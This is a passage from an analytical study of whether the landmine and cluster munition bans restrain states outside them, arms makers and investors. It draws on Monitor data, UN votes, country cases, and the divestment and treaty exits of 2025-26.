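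This link to the campaigns could bias the counts in either direction, because a campaign has reason to exaggerate violations when it wants attention and to play them down when it wants the treaty to look successful. But its researchers have been fairly careful. They accuse Ukraine, a treaty member with wide public sympathy, of producing and using antipersonnel mines. They also decline to confirm allegations that Israel, Pakistan and possibly the United States used cluster munitions, according to Mines Action Canada, one of the campaign's member groups.

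The bigger problem is access, because the Monitor works from public information and does not send researchers into war zones. It can count Colombian incidents from a government database, but for eastern Iran it relies heavily on local human rights groups and can't tell exactly when mines were laid. It has inferred the spread of mines in Myanmar from photographs of stocks that rebels captured from the army every month between January 2022 and August 2025. Much of the evidence from Ukraine now comes from soldiers' social media posts, a kind of source that didn't exist in 1999. Mine use may therefore appear to have grown partly because researchers can see more of it, although better phones can't explain the rise in casualties in Myanmar and Syria.

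The reporting periods also overlap. The 2024 report covers mid-2023 to October 2024, and the next one begins in mid-2024, so the same minelaying can put a government on two lists. The lists are therefore better evidence of which governments used mines recently than of how often they used them.

### Who joins and who stays out

In the latest reports, one of the treaty's 162 members used antipersonnel mines, compared with four of the 35 states outside it. The difference may not be due to the treaty, because states choose whether to join, and those with no wish to use mines give up little by joining.

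Suppose 160 states would never lay mines, with or without a treaty, and 40 others would each lay them in one year out of ten. If the 160 join and the 40 stay out, then in an average year four outsiders and no members lay mines. Those figures are very close to the real ones, even though the treaty in this example changes no state's behaviour.

The same process can also hide a real effect on outsiders. A state that gives up mines because of the stigma has little reason to stay outside the treaty, so it tends to join and is no longer counted as a non-party. More than a dozen countries joined after voting for UN resolutions in favour of the treaty. The remaining non-parties are increasingly states that did not respond to pressure, so their record provides little evidence about those that did.

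The treaty also attracted states that had produced mines. In 2025 its members included 36 former producers, several of which had exported widely. A statistical study could try to compare members and non-parties that faced similar threats, but it would have very few cases because only four or five governments use mines in a typical recent year. It is more informative to follow a single country as its circumstances change, or to compare how it treats two weapons when it has banned only one of them.

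### What non-parties say at the United Nations

In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower looks for the Mine Ban Treaty's influence in how non-parties argue as well as in what they do. The best long record of their arguments is the annual UN resolution urging all states to join the treaty.

Support has grown since 1997, when 142 states voted for the resolution, 18 abstained and none opposed it. In December 2024 the vote was 173 to one, with 14 abstentions. Most of the new support came from countries that had joined the treaty. The number of states abstaining or voting against rose from 18 in 1997 to 23 in 2002 and 2003, and had fallen only to 15 by 2024. Twelve countries have abstained throughout, including India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, both Koreas and the United States. Russia abstained with them until 2022, the first year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2023 became the first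 country to vote against the resolution.

Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea gave much the same explanation for abstaining in 2024. They said they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their particular security needs. Bower treats such statements as evidence of influence, because the speakers accept the goal and ask only for an exemption. The statements are also very easy to make, and Iran made one in a year when researchers were reporting new mines on its borders. Singapore voted in favour while insisting that states have a sovereign right to acquire arms for self-defence and that a blanket ban might be counterproductive.

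| State outside the treaty | Government use of mines in the 2025 and 2026 reports | Production in the 2025 report | UN vote, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None reported | Keeps the option | For |
| India | None reported | Active | Abstained |
| Pakistan | None reported | Keeps the option | Abstained |
| South Korea | None reported | Active | Abstained |
| Israel | None reported | Stopped | Abstained |
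| Iran | Reported | Keeps the option | Abstained |
| North Korea | Reported | Keeps the option | Abstained |
| Myanmar | Reported | Active | For |
| Russia | Reported | Active | Against |

Votes on the resolution are a poor guide to conduct. India and Pakistan abstained and apparently laid no mines, while Myanmar has voted in favour since 2022 even though its army has laid them all over the country. After the military coup of February 2021, Myanmar's UN seat stayed with the elected government's ambassador, who opposed the generals. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines treats Myanmar's support as a contradiction, but the ambassador's opposition to the generals is a simpler explanation, so the votes are not evidence of whether the army feels any stigma.

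### Outsiders that mostly held back

Among the large non-parties, China has one of the cleanest records on mines. In 1996 it announced that it would stop exporting antipersonnel mines that fell short of the standards in Amended Protocol II, and its officials have since said that it exports none. China made the announcement before governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty, and it took the standard from a weaker agreement it had helped write. The halt therefore supports the case for including great powers in a lenient treaty more than the case for using a strict treaty to shame those that stay out. It is also weak evidence of what China would do in a war, because its army has not fought a major one since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

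After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other along the border for months, and both laid mines there, many of them on farmland. The Mine Ban Treaty had been in force for almost three years, and this was one of the largest minelaying operations since it began. Amended Protocol II, which both countries had accepted, did not forbid such minefields. If the stigma affected either government, the effect was too weak to prevent the minelaying.

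India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, and neither government is on the Monitor's list of mine users for that year. The fighting lasted four days and consisted mostly of missiles, drones and artillery, so neither army had time to prepare a fixed line or much reason to want one. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the lack of recorded mine use to twenty more years of stigma. India still appears to be making antipersonnel mines, as we would expect from a government that thinks it may need to mine the border again.

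South Korea criticizes other countries' mines, but it appears to be producing or developing antipersonnel mines itself, and it abstains at the UN. It was among at least 46 countries that condemned or expressed concern about Russia's mines in Ukraine. In July 2024 its army used loudspeakers on the border to draw attention to new North Korean mines, and television stations warned the public that heavy rain could wash them south. South Korea clearly believes that drawing attention to mines embarrasses an enemy, but it hasn't concluded that it should do without them on the same border.

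Israel is the most plausible example of restraint during a war. It had stopped making antipersonnel mines, and the Monitor did not identify it as a user while its troops were fighting in Gaza and Lebanon. But those troops were mostly on the offensive, so either stigma or concern for its own soldiers could explain Israel's conduct. Its return to producing cluster munitions makes a strong aversion to stigmatised weapons less likely.

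### Outsiders that did not

Myanmar's army has laid antipersonnel mines in every year the Monitor has covered. Use grew after the coup, as armed resistance spread and soldiers withdrew into isolated bases. The army puts mines around these bases and beside phone towers and energy pipelines, and troops have sometimes buried a mortar round under a mine to make the explosion larger. Almost two-thirds of the country's townships are now contaminated to some degree, according to a Monitor researcher quoted in *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Recorded casualties doubled to 2,029 in 2024 and were 1,891 in 2025, the highest of any country in both years.

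In 2019 a defence ministry official openly told the Monitor that troops lay mines around infrastructure, and around their own positions when they are few in number, and that they warn villagers if the mines are close to a village. A government ashamed of the weapon would have been more likely to deny using it or blame the rebels. The army's treatment of civilians since then makes it even harder to imagine that foreign disapproval of a weapon would restrain it. Soldiers have made villagers walk ahead of them through mined areas, and in January 2024 they reportedly demanded 1.5 million kyats (about $700) from a man whose cow had set off a mine, then butchered the cow when he could not pay.

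Myanmar makes its own mines, so outsiders also have little they could withhold from its generals to reduce the supply. Bangladesh, whose citizens keep losing limbs to mines along the border with Myanmar, condemned their use at the UN in 2024, with no visible result.

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. Some date from Soviet times, but markings on others show that Russian factories made them as recently as 2021. One of these newer mines, the POM-3, uses a seismic sensor to detect an approaching person and had been in development since at least 2015. Russia was funding better ways for victims to set off mines while the Pentagon was funding weapons that a soldier would have to fire. So Russian planners expected to use antipersonnel mines years before the invasion, and did not consider the stigma reason enough to develop something else.

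Russian forces now also drop mines from drones. Human Rights Watch verified footage of drones scattering small blast mines in residential parts of Kherson, where one resident said that some arrived in plastic bags, possibly as a disguise. The large coalition that condemned Russia was already sending weapons to Ukraine and had imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, so criticism of its mines could add little pressure. After a year and a half of this criticism, Russia switched from abstaining on the UN resolution to voting against it.

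Iran and North Korea use mines mainly to control their borders, unlike Myanmar and Russia, which are fighting large wars. In Iran's Sistan-Balochistan province, researchers and residents blame the Revolutionary Guards for unmarked mines that have killed farmers, refugees and people who carry fuel across the border for a living. The evidence is weaker than for Myanmar or Russia because it consists largely of accidents in places that people had used safely before the Guards visited.

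North Korea has been mining roads and hillsides near the South since late 2023. Korean campaigners say it has also laid mines along the Chinese border to stop defections and smuggling. In June 2024 South Korea's military reported that several explosions had killed or injured North Korean soldiers laying mines, but that the work continued. Danger to an army's own troops restrains mine use much less where commanders can accept such losses and nobody at home can complain.

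### Cluster munitions in Thailand and Iran

UN News reports that ten countries, all outside the treaty, used cluster munitions in the first 15 years of the cluster convention. Roughly 85 states were non-parties in 2026, so here too most outsiders did not use the weapon, and most had no occasion to. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the text in 2008.

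Thailand is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty but not to the cluster convention. In July 2025 Thai soldiers stepped on mines near the disputed border with Cambodia, and Thailand accused Cambodian forces of recently laying them. Four days of heavy fighting followed. On 24 July, Thailand formally asked the UN Secretary-General to seek clarification from Cambodia under the mine treaty's compliance procedure, and in August it presented its evidence to 40 diplomats in Geneva. Cambodia, which also belongs to the mine treaty, denied the charge and said the mines were old. A British-based expert who examined pictures of the mines thought the weapons had been in the ground for no more than a few months.

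Thailand also used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025, while appealing to the landmine ban in the same conflict. It had joined the landmine ban but not the ban on cluster munitions, and general disapproval of weapons that kill civilians long after a war did not stop it from using them. This supports the view that a formal promise restrains governments more than stigma does. Another possible explanation is that cluster munitions suit a short exchange of artillery fire, while mines would have been less useful to Thailand in four days of fighting. Cambodia's case is also a reason not to rely too much on promises, because if the accusation is true, a treaty member broke one.

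Iran used cluster munitions repeatedly against Israel in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with it. It was firing ballistic missiles at a country with strong air defences, and a warhead that scatters submunitions over a wide area can do damage without a precise hit. Iran was under attack and already heavily sanctioned, so it had a military reason to use the weapon and very little reputation to protect among its enemies.

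Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) gives a more hopeful interpretation of how states outside the convention behave. It cites protests by two of them, Israel and Cambodia, against the alleged use of cluster munitions on their territory as evidence that the stigma has influenced such states. Like Admiral Cooper's condemnation of Iran, these protests show that the accusation is useful, but they don't show that the accuser would give up the weapon. Israel signed its contract to produce cluster munitions for the United States in the month the Monitor's report appeared.

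### Armed groups

Rebels and militias can't join treaties, but they use mines in more countries than governments do. In its 2025 findings, Landmine Monitor recorded mine use by armed groups in 13 countries, ten of them members of the Mine Ban Treaty. Improvised mines, which armed groups typically make themselves, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, about a third of the world total. In Colombia, a member for more than two decades, a government database recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use that year, 708 of them attributed to dissidents who had rejected the peace deal with the FARC guerrilla army.

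Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, offers such groups a Deed of Commitment, a written promise to give up antipersonnel mines, which 48 groups have signed. Others have made their own declarations or accepted a ban in a peace agreement. In all, at least 70 groups have renounced mines since 1997, but none did so between January 2024 and October 2025.

Gleditsch, Hug, Schubiger and colleagues (2018), in *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors*, asked why a rebel group would renounce a useful weapon and whether signing changes what anyone does. They modelled the decision as a game in which the rebels' and the government's willingness to commit and comply depends on what each expects from the other. Their evidence on mines supports a connection between the two sides' choices. If the government still uses mines, a group that wants foreign recognition can gain more from renouncing them, because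 it looks better by comparison, but it also gives up more.

Self-selection is at least as serious a problem with armed groups as it is with states. A group that is winning, or that depends on the goodwill of local villagers, may have stopped laying mines before anyone asked it to sign. Commitments can also collapse when the war changes. Eight ethnic armed groups in Myanmar promised in a 2015 ceasefire agreement to stop planting mines, but that promise appears to have lapsed since the coup. Maoist rebels in India have issued warnings about mined areas and expressed regret for a villager's death, but they went on using mines.

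### What separated the two groups

War was the most important difference, and the type of war mattered as much as whether there was one. India and Pakistan laid mines when their armies spent months facing each other across a border, but apparently laid none during a four-day exchange of missiles. Myanmar's army needed mines more as its troops became fewer and more isolated. Iran and North Korea are exceptions because both mined their borders without a large ground war, but they too wanted to stop people from crossing fixed lines.

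Domestic critics seem to matter less than we might hope. All four governments that recently laid mines from outside the treaty silence or imprison their opponents, and none faces questions about mines from a free press. That fits the American pattern, where pressure came from a few legislators and campaigners. But Thailand and Ukraine, which have much livelier political debate than Myanmar or North Korea, still used cluster munitions. In a war with a neighbour, critics at home may be few, and voters may be angrier about enemy fire than about their own army's cluster munitions.

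Foreign opinion also restrains a government only if the foreigners it depends on object to the weapons. Russia, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea had already lost most of the Western goodwill that a ban on mines might have protected, and they could get weapons from one another or make their own. Ukraine needed Western support more than almost any other country, but its most important supplier, the United States, sent it both cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines, so using them did not put that support at risk.

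## Manufacturers, investors and arms customers

Companies are sometimes easier to pressure than the governments they supply. The United States, Singapore and South Korea have joined neither treaty, but arms makers in all three raise money from pension funds and banks in countries that have joined. Between 2015 and 2020, Singapore Technologies Engineering (ST Engineering), the American company Textron and the South Korean company Hanwha gave up cluster munitions that were still legal at home.

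Pressure on manufacturers starts when a treaty member decides that owning shares in a company that makes banned weapons amounts to helping it. Funds in that country sell their shares and publish the company's name, and other investors copy them. The company's managers then have to decide whether the weapon earns enough to justify losing those investors. But a company may also drop a weapon because customers have stopped ordering it.

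### From a treaty clause to a shareholding

In April 2001 Norway's central bank, which invests the country's oil revenue, asked ST Engineering whether it made landmines. A subsidiary replied that it did not make them for export. Singapore's defence ministry had already told Landmine Monitor that the subsidiary made antipersonnel mines for Singapore's own forces.

Norway's finance ministry asked the Petroleum Fund Advisory Commission on International Law whether owning shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering could break the Mine Ban Treaty. The state oil fund could own at most 3 per cent of any company and normally didn't vote its shares, but the commission concluded in *Question of whether investments in Singapore Technologies Engineering can imply a violation* (2002) that even a modest holding could be a violation. The treaty forbids members to assist, encourage or induce mine production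 "in any way" and sets no minimum amount of help. It also makes no difference that the production is legal in Singapore, because the duty falls on Norway.

A fund usually buys shares from another investor, so the company receives no new money. The advisers answered this objection by arguing that any investment supports a company to some degree, and that a purchase by Norway's fund might lead other investors to follow. In their view, a holding too small to "assist" production would probably still "encourage" it. This is a broad reading of the treaty. Buying a truck from the same company would give it more money than buying its shares from another investor, yet few lawyers would call the truck purchase a violation.

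Members of the cluster munition convention still disagree about whether its ban on assistance covers investment in producers. At least 38 members and signatories say it does, while Germany, Japan and Sweden are among the few that have said such investment is allowed, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Eleven members have passed laws that explicitly ban it: Belgium (2007), Ireland (2008), Luxembourg and New Zealand (2009), Samoa (2012), Liechtenstein, the Netherlands and Switzerland (2013), Saint Kitts and Nevis (2014), Spain (2015) and Italy (2021). Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which have some of the largest banks and funds among the members, have no such law, though some of their financial institutions have voluntarily stopped investing in producers.

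### Lists of makers and lists of their investors

Norway's fund excluded ST Engineering in 2002, its first exclusion on ethical grounds. It later set up a Council on Ethics to recommend exclusions, and in June 2005 the council advised the fund to drop makers of cluster munitions, including the American companies General Dynamics and L-3. The council later recommended excluding Poongsan of South Korea in 2006, Hanwha and the German company Rheinmetall in 2007, and Textron in 2008.

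A company could get off the fund's exclusion list by stopping production. The fund removed L-3 after the company stopped making components, and readmitted General Dynamics in 2019, fourteen years after excluding it. The possibility of readmission gives managers a reason to stop production that a permanent ban would not.

Campaigners also published the names of investors. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, did so in regular reports called *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions*. In October 2009 campaigners counted $20 billion of investment by leading financial institutions. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that by June 2016 PAX had found 158 institutions with more than $28 billion invested in seven producers in China, South Korea and the United States. Textron accounted for a large part of the total, with about $12.4 billion from 49 institutions by PAX's count, according to *Success for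 Cluster Munitions Divestment* (Conn 2016).

These sums cover everything an institution had invested in a company, and Textron also made aircraft and commercial vehicles, so the sums do not measure the money behind cluster munitions. They are more useful as a record of how many investors had ignored the campaign. After seven years of publicity, large institutions still held billions of dollars in companies that PAX had repeatedly named.

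### Cluster bombs in Yemen

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen. Reports that it was using cluster munitions followed almost immediately. The Cluster Munition Coalition counts at least seven types in at least 23 attacks between 2015 and 2017. The Monitor recorded 104 cluster munition casualties in Yemen in 2015.

Many of the weapons were old, but some were Textron's CBU-105, the sensor-fuzed bomb that was supposed to solve the problem of duds. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) describes this as the first documented use of the bomb by a foreign buyer. Human Rights Watch researchers found several of the bombs with submunitions that had failed to disperse or explode, and reported that a sticker on one casing showed Textron had made the bomb in July 2012. These finds can't establish a failure rate, because a submunition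 that works leaves much less to photograph. But they cast doubt on the claim that the CBU-105 met the American 1 per cent limit on duds, much as the duds in Lebanon had done for the M85.

Saudi officials publicly denied that the coalition was using cluster munitions, while researchers continued to document their use. Saudi Arabia later promised to stop using one British-made type, but the coalition had used at least seven types.

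In late May 2016, the Obama administration quietly suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch thought that civilian suffering may have influenced the decision, and that American export law probably did too, since it forbids buyers to use the weapons where civilians are known to be present. The law let officials who wanted a suspension justify it without condemning the weapon or accepting the convention.

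On 16 June the House of Representatives voted on an amendment by John Conyers that would have barred spending to approve such transfers to Saudi Arabia. It failed by 204 votes to 216, so a switch by seven members would have passed it. The close vote was a sign to manufacturers that future sales could face trouble in Congress.

### Textron: fewer orders and difficult approvals

On 30 August 2016 Textron told American regulators that it would stop making the weapon. Its *Form 8-K* (2016) cites "reduced orders" and adds that foreign sales needed approval from both the executive branch and Congress, which the "current political environment" had made hard to get.

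Textron did not say how much of its business the CBU-105 cluster bomb represented. Its whole defence systems division earned about $1.5 billion in 2015, out of the company's total revenue of $13.4 billion (Textron, 2016). The weapon's share was therefore below 12 per cent, and probably far below, because the division also sold armoured vehicles and other equipment. Individual orders could still be large. In 2008 the American government notified Congress of a possible sale of 510 CBU-105s and related services to India for up to $375 million.

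Orders like India's kept the CBU-105 in production. The Pentagon had budgeted nothing for new ones since 2007, and Defense Daily reported that Ellen Lord, the division's chief executive, said international sales helped keep production lines running. When the American government stopped shipments to Saudi Arabia, Textron lost sales to an important customer and had reason to doubt that officials would approve sales to the next one.

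Local activists had been demonstrating outside Textron's headquarters in Providence, Rhode Island, and police arrested three of them in April after they chained themselves to the front doors. A company spokesman, David Sylvestre, said the small protests "played no role" in what he called a business decision, according to Providence Business News' *Textron undergoing restructuring, no changes planned for Prov*. The order figures support him, although a company has an obvious reason not to encourage protesters by admitting that they succeeded.

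Investors may have had more influence. The financial analyst Carter Copeland wrote that the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds, and that dropping it could open the company to "most of Europe". PAX cited his note as evidence that financial pressure worked. But Copeland was describing a benefit of the decision after Textron had announced it, which doesn't establish why the board made it. Norway's council had recommended excluding Textron eight years earlier, and the company kept making the bombs while it had customers for them.

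The most plausible explanation is that Textron decided to stop making cluster munitions because it had lost sales, and that the prospect of regaining investors made the decision easier. Stigma contributed indirectly to the lost sales, because campaigners had documented cluster munition attacks in Yemen and Congress had limited exports to weapons that leave few duds. However, the Pentagon stopped buying cluster munitions before the Convention on Cluster Munitions existed, so Textron's dependence on foreign customers had other causes.

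Textron later delivered its last CBU-105s, and Orbital ATK stopped making a rocket motor for the weapon. Landmine Monitor reports that in April 2018 the US Army awarded a $71 million contract for 1,250 BONUS artillery shells from Sweden. The convention permits these shells, each of which contains two submunitions that detect individual targets. The purchase was close to the best result campaigners could expect from a country outside the treaty, because the army met part of its need with a weapon that treaty members also accept.

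### ST Engineering: an answer to investors

ST Engineering credited investors most clearly. In November 2015 its president, Tan Pheng Hock, wrote to PAX that the company no longer made antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions or their main components. He explained that "we often get asked by the investment community" about the company's position on such weapons. ST Engineering then published the commitment on its website.

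Singapore Technologies Engineering had produced at least two versions of a 155 mm artillery shell containing 64 submunitions with mechanical self-destruct fuses, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Singapore Technologies Engineering stops production of cluster munitions*. The company doesn't appear to have published what share of its revenue came from these shells or from mines, but it probably gave up little revenue by stopping. In November 2008 Singapore's government had announced an indefinite moratorium on exporting cluster munitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. That left Singapore's armed forces as the company's one obvious customer, and they could buy only a limited number of shells in peacetime.

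The two explanations are compatible. A company that sells a weapon to one small army has little reason to answer investors' questions about it year after year. If Singapore had been at war or had allowed exports, the same questions might have had no effect. The company also took thirteen years to make the announcement after Norway excluded it in 2002.

There is no sign that production has resumed. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Singapore Technologies Engineering Ltd* (2015) records the company's confirmation that the commitment covers all its subsidiaries, so it had not moved the work to another part of the group. Norway's fund readmitted the company in September 2016. The Monitor still lists Singapore as a producer because its government has never ruled out future production, and one company's commitment does not prevent the state from ordering from another.

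### Hanwha: production under a new owner

Hanwha confirmed to Norway's fund in 2007 that it made cluster munitions, and the fund excluded it. For more than a decade the exclusion had no visible effect. In 2018, Stop Explosive Investments noted that Hanwha still had not answered PAX's requests for information or said that it would stop making cluster munitions.

On 30 July 2020 Hanwha announced that it would separate its dispersed munitions business into a new firm, Korea Defense Industry (KDI). Hwang reports in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector* that Hanwha wanted to remove uncertainty about "global safety and environmental standards" and improve its growth prospects. It first intended to keep KDI as a subsidiary, then decided to sell it completely, citing the international community's expectations. A subsidiary would not have satisfied investors such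 as Norway's fund, whose advisers had treated ST Engineering and its subsidiary as one company in 2002.

Hanwha sold 312,000 of KDI's 400,000 shares for 7.8 billion won. The buyer was Defense K, a company set up mainly by employees who were moving to KDI, and Hanwha planned to give those employees the remaining shares, according to Park in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)*. The price valued KDI at 10 billion won, or roughly $9 million, while the Hanwha group had assets of nearly $90 billion in 2011. A sale to staff may understate a business's value, but with about 220 employees KDI was clearly a tiny part of the group.

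Weak demand could also explain the sale. BankTrack reported earlier that the South Korean government was the only customer for Hanwha's munitions. Officials said that no company in the country made cluster munitions in 2016 or 2020, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*. But weak demand would not explain why Hanwha rejected its original plan to keep KDI as a subsidiary. That change, and its publication of details of the sale in English for overseas investors, suggest that investors' opinion mattered.

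The sale made Hanwha acceptable to some investors again without requiring any factory to close. The Council on Ethics (2021) recommended that Norway's fund readmit the company because KDI had taken over the production of cluster munitions. The Norwegian pension company KLP, which had excluded Hanwha in 2008, readmitted it in November 2025 for the same reason (KLP, 2025).

Both investors were consistent. Their rules exist to keep them from profiting from banned weapons, and once Hanwha had sold the business, investing in Hanwha no longer meant profiting from them. Campaigners wanted production to end. Closing a production line satisfies both groups, but selling it to the company's staff satisfies only the investors.

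South Korea has since resumed production. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition, the defence ministry confirmed in June 2025 that "a defense contractor did produce cluster munitions in 2024", but refused to disclose the types. The ministry did not name the contractor, which could have been KDI or Poongsan, the country's other known maker. Either way, the government still had a supplier after Hanwha's exit.

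Supporters of disinvestment could argue that KDI is weaker outside a large group because it has less capital, can't rely on profits from other products, and may struggle to borrow from foreign banks. Those disadvantages might eventually put a firm out of business if it had to find its own customers, but they matter much less if a government wants the weapon and will pay for it. Foreign funds also have much less influence over KDI's owners than over those of a large listed company, because KDI belongs to its employees and the funds have no shares to threaten to sell.

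### When the state takes over the demand

The arms company Elbit bought the last Israeli maker of cluster munitions in late 2018 and confirmed in October 2020 that it had stopped producing and selling the M999, an Israeli antipersonnel cluster shell. The Cluster Munition Coalition names Elbit among the companies that stopped partly because financial institutions had asked about prohibited weapons. But the US Army adopted the M999 design as the XM1208 and has been importing parts from Israel in cooperation with the Israeli defence ministry. It isn't clear whether the original manufacturer is involved.

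The XM1208 artillery shell holds nine submunitions, few enough to meet the numerical limit in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' exclusion for precise weapons, but the Cluster Munition Coalition thinks it may still count as a cluster munition. In September 2025, a manufacturer owned by the Israeli state won a contract to supply the shell to the United States. Because the state owns the company, private investors have no shares in it to sell.

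Evidence of production has become more common. The coalition's 2025 report found signs of new production in Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea. A year later Human Rights Watch reported evidence from nine countries, including Poland and Romania. Part of the increase may reflect better information, since governments rarely announce production. But Poland and Romania border Ukraine, where both armies have used cluster munitions heavily.

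Romania also shows that one company's decision can achieve little when demand returns. The firm AEROTEH told the Monitor in July 2023 that it had decided in 2008 to stay out of cluster munitions, and its shareholders had voted in 2022 to remove arms and ammunition from its registered activities. Three years after that statement, Romania was on the list of countries with evidence of new production.

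Treaty members can still make business harder for producers outside the treaties. At an arms fair in Paris in June 2024, Indian and South Korean exhibitors promoted shells containing submunitions. The organisers closed the displays, as French law arguably required, after Amnesty International's French branch alerted them. The exhibitors lost a chance to advertise to foreign buyers, but their own governments remained free to order the shells.

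Members don't always use the control they have. The planned transfer of Turkish stocks to Ukraine, described earlier, was to go through private Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Bulgaria belongs to the cluster convention, which legally bars it from helping with such a transfer. If a Bulgarian company can broker the shipment of nearly 50,000 cluster munitions, the problem is a member's weak enforcement of the treaty rather than the resistance of states outside it.

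American political opposition to these sales has also weakened. In July 2025 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, proposed to ban the use of government funds to export or transfer cluster munitions. The House Armed Services Committee rejected their amendment by 42 votes to 15. The vote isn't directly comparable with the narrow defeat of the 2016 proposal, which concerned only Saudi Arabia and went before the whole House. But the later result would give a manufacturer deciding whether to enter the business much less reason for concern.

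### Investors and rearmament

The financial case for excluding arms makers has also weakened. *Interpreting Controversial Weapons*, a 2026 article by the share-index company MSCI, describes a sustained period in which aerospace and defence shares outperformed the market. Fund managers who avoid these shares now have to explain the lost returns to savers, while many European governments want more money to go into weapons production.

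This puts pressure first on broad rules against investing in arms companies. A fund can drop such a rule and start buying shares in makers of tanks and ammunition while still excluding makers of cluster munitions. In the eleven countries with disinvestment laws, financial institutions must keep at least the restrictions those laws impose. KLP readmitted Hanwha in November 2025 under its existing rule on cluster munitions, because the company had sold its cluster munitions business.

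Elsewhere, investors can loosen their rules more easily. MSCI notes that controversial weapons have no universal definition, so investors develop their own criteria, often with their reputation closely in mind. They must decide, for example, whether to exclude only the company that builds a complete weapon or also the one that supplies part of the aircraft that carries it. An investor who excludes a company mainly to avoid criticism can narrow the definition when criticism fades, without declaring cluster munitions acceptable.

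## Treaty members that left or suspended the mine ban

A government that belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty and wants antipersonnel mines back has to withdraw publicly and explain why. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five European governments became the first to leave the treaty. Ukraine could not leave because it was at war, so it announced that it had suspended the treaty instead.

These governments were members of the treaty when they made their decisions, but their cases are directly relevant to states outside it. Members face a legal duty as well as the stigma. All five had also taken part in the treaty's meetings, voted for the yearly UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. If the duty and the stigma together did not restrain these governments once they feared an invasion, the stigma alone is unlikely to restrain a state that has the same fear and never joined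 the treaty.

### Lithuania leaves the cluster convention

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Lithuania had no cluster munitions when it left, because every member had destroyed its stocks by the end of 2023, but leaving freed it to acquire them. Its neighbour Poland had always been free to do so because it never joined the convention.

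The condemnation doesn't seem to have discouraged the Lithuanian government. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty too.

### Five exits from the mine ban

The four ministers wrote that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced on 1 April that his government would also prepare to leave. He conceded that Finland faced no immediate military threat, but said leaving would give it more ways to prepare in case that changed.

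The International Campaign to Ban Landmines points out that three of the five armies had recently said they could manage without the mines. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not consider them "a critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that modern weapons could do the job better, that landmines were not effective against mechanised infantry, and that watching minefields day and night would tie up many soldiers. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country could defend itself without leaving the treaty, but three months later the defence minister recommended leaving.

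If those assessments were sincere, a fairly modest military benefit outweighed the legal duty and the stigma. But an army barred from owning a weapon has good reason to plan without it and to say the plan works. The Finnish statement stressed that the forces had adapted to existing agreements. Finland's government finished a review of the question in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell how much the military judgement changed and how much politicians overrode it.

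The treaty's exit rule encouraged these governments to leave early. Article 20, like the matching rule in the cluster convention, requires six months' notice, and a state at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over. This prevents a member from dropping the ban when it most wants mines, and it kept Ukraine in the treaty. But a government that fears an invasion can't wait to see whether it comes, and Orpo's position is more coherent than it sounds because only a country at peace can be sure of getting out.

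| State | Notice given | Exit | Announced plans for antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Production a possible future option |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Tens of thousands or more, partly from its own industry |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
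| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million sought from domestic makers |

### What the leavers plan to buy

Lithuania's deputy defence minister, Karolis Aleksa, said his government would spend "hundreds of millions of euros" on antitank and antipersonnel mines combined, Eunews reported. He expected to order tens of thousands of antipersonnel mines, possibly more, according to Militarnyi's *Finland and Lithuania Plan to Produce Anti-Personnel Mines for Themselves and Ukraine*. Simple antipersonnel mines cost very little, so most of the money will presumably go to antitank mines, which Lithuania could have bought without leaving the treaty.

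Finland began a procurement process as it left the treaty and expects the first models in 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026). StratPost's *Finland Plans Landmines After Ottawa-Ban Exit* reports that the Finnish armed forces want simple mines first and will consider sensors, remote control and self-neutralisation later. Finland thus treats the kind of feature that American officials cite to defend their mines as optional. It plans a million mines, which would roughly replace the stockpile it finished destroying in 2015.

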